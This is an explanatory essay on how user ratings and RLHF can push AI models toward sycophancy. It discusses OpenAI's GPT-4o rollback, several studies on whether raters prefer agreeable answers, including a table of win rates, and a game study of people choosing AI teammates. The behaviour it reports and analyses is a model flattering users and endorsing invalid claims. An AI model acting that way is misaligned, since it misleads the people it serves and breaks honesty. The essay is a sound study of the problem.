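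OpenAI released the model because users had liked it, despite the testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

The trial with users could not have checked the new reward well, because both relied on whether people liked the answers. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

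The episode is limited evidence about user ratings because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures that separate their effects. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The testers were right this once, but we don't know how often their vague doubts about other releases were groundless.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

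### Do raters prefer agreement?

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference labels and found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. This is some evidence for a conclusion one might easily draw from GPT-4o, that people reward flattery and any model trained on their preferences will learn to flatter.

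*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests two reasons raters may favor answers that agree with the user. A rater may prefer an answer because it feels supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and so see nothing wrong with the answer. The second is more likely when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so the paper proposes having someone else label them and conjectures that this would benefit the trained model.

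A study from Meta disputes that raters generally favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier measurements often treated all agreement as a fault, even though a good answer agrees with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France. They therefore had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it, from a strong challenge to explicit approval. The model's judgements matched the majority label from three researchers on 275 of 299 examples, although the researchers had discussed the disputed examples before settling their labels.

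Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this to three preference datasets. One came from Arena, and another from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had to choose the answer they would find more helpful. The third was Community Alignment. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), it was created by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to follow their own opinions.

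| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Answers equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The researchers call the preference for agreement weak and say it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as with true factual claims. Both points are fair, but the many ties make the gaps look smaller. When one answer was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Arena data and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 59% win rate is a score advantage of about 0.36.

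Arena also had a worrying result that doesn't show in the averages. When a user made an invalid moral claim, such as one about who was to blame in a quarrel, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. It was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues required at least 100 comparisons for such a figure, so the Arena gap could rest on little more than that. Even with so few comparisons, and if half of them were ties, the true gap would probably be above 10 points.

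Higher stakes had no consistent effect. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in the Anthropic data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because the raters saw their role differently. Arena's voters may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment may have encouraged people to think about values. But Community Alignment's instructions also asked people for their own opinions, so the role alone may not explain much. The three groups also saw different prompts and answers, so a better test would show the same answers to all three.

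These results show that raters do not nearly always reward flattery, but even a slight preference for it can have a large effect after training. As the selection example above shows, a trait becomes more common if, among the answers a model already gives, those with the trait tend to get higher reward. The harder the developer selects, the more common the trait becomes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a similar condition for RLHF, according to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). A reward model that has seen many true claims may also learn to reward agreement in general, even when the claim is false.

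Sycophancy also has sources other than preference labels. Across 14 models, adding a description of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. This may be relevant to GPT-4o, since OpenAI reports that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Choosing a worse-scoring teammate

People can prefer a worse-performing system even when they know exactly what its goal is. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a game with an AI partner, catching moving targets for points. The goal was the highest possible team score, which the screen displayed throughout. Each person played one round with each of two AI partners and then chose a favourite. They did this once with few targets and once with many.

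There were five AI partners. One ignored the human player and went after as many points as it could, often taking targets the person was already chasing. The others held back in various ways, such as by keeping to a different part of the screen.

When targets were scarce, the partner that ignored people achieved the highest team score, but players chose it in only 20% of its pairings. When targets were plentiful, its team score was a close second, and players chose it 23% of the time. It would have been among the favourites if people had judged partners by the team's results.

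Neither the human's score nor the AI's score predicted which partner people chose. People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and they disliked having their targets taken when targets were scarce. Many explained their choice by saying that the inconsiderate partner was not a good teammate.

The players' choices may have been reasonable, since a game is partly for fun. Someone who has to use a system every day may also reasonably give up a few points for one that doesn't get in the way. The players gave up very little, because the partner that Mayer and colleagues call Omit won 65% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 62% when they were plentiful, with team scores close to the best in both conditions. Still, a developer who trained AI partners on these choices would be rewarding considerate behaviour and even scores, and would have to measure points separately.

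Players in this game could see the team's score on the screen, but in everyday use people often have to guess how much an AI system has helped them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared the time and effort people expected to spend on simple tasks, such as naming five Olympic medallists, with what they actually spent, and concluded that people overestimate the benefits of using AI for such tasks. A user who says that a chatbot saves time may therefore be reporting an expectation, so measured time would be a better criterion.
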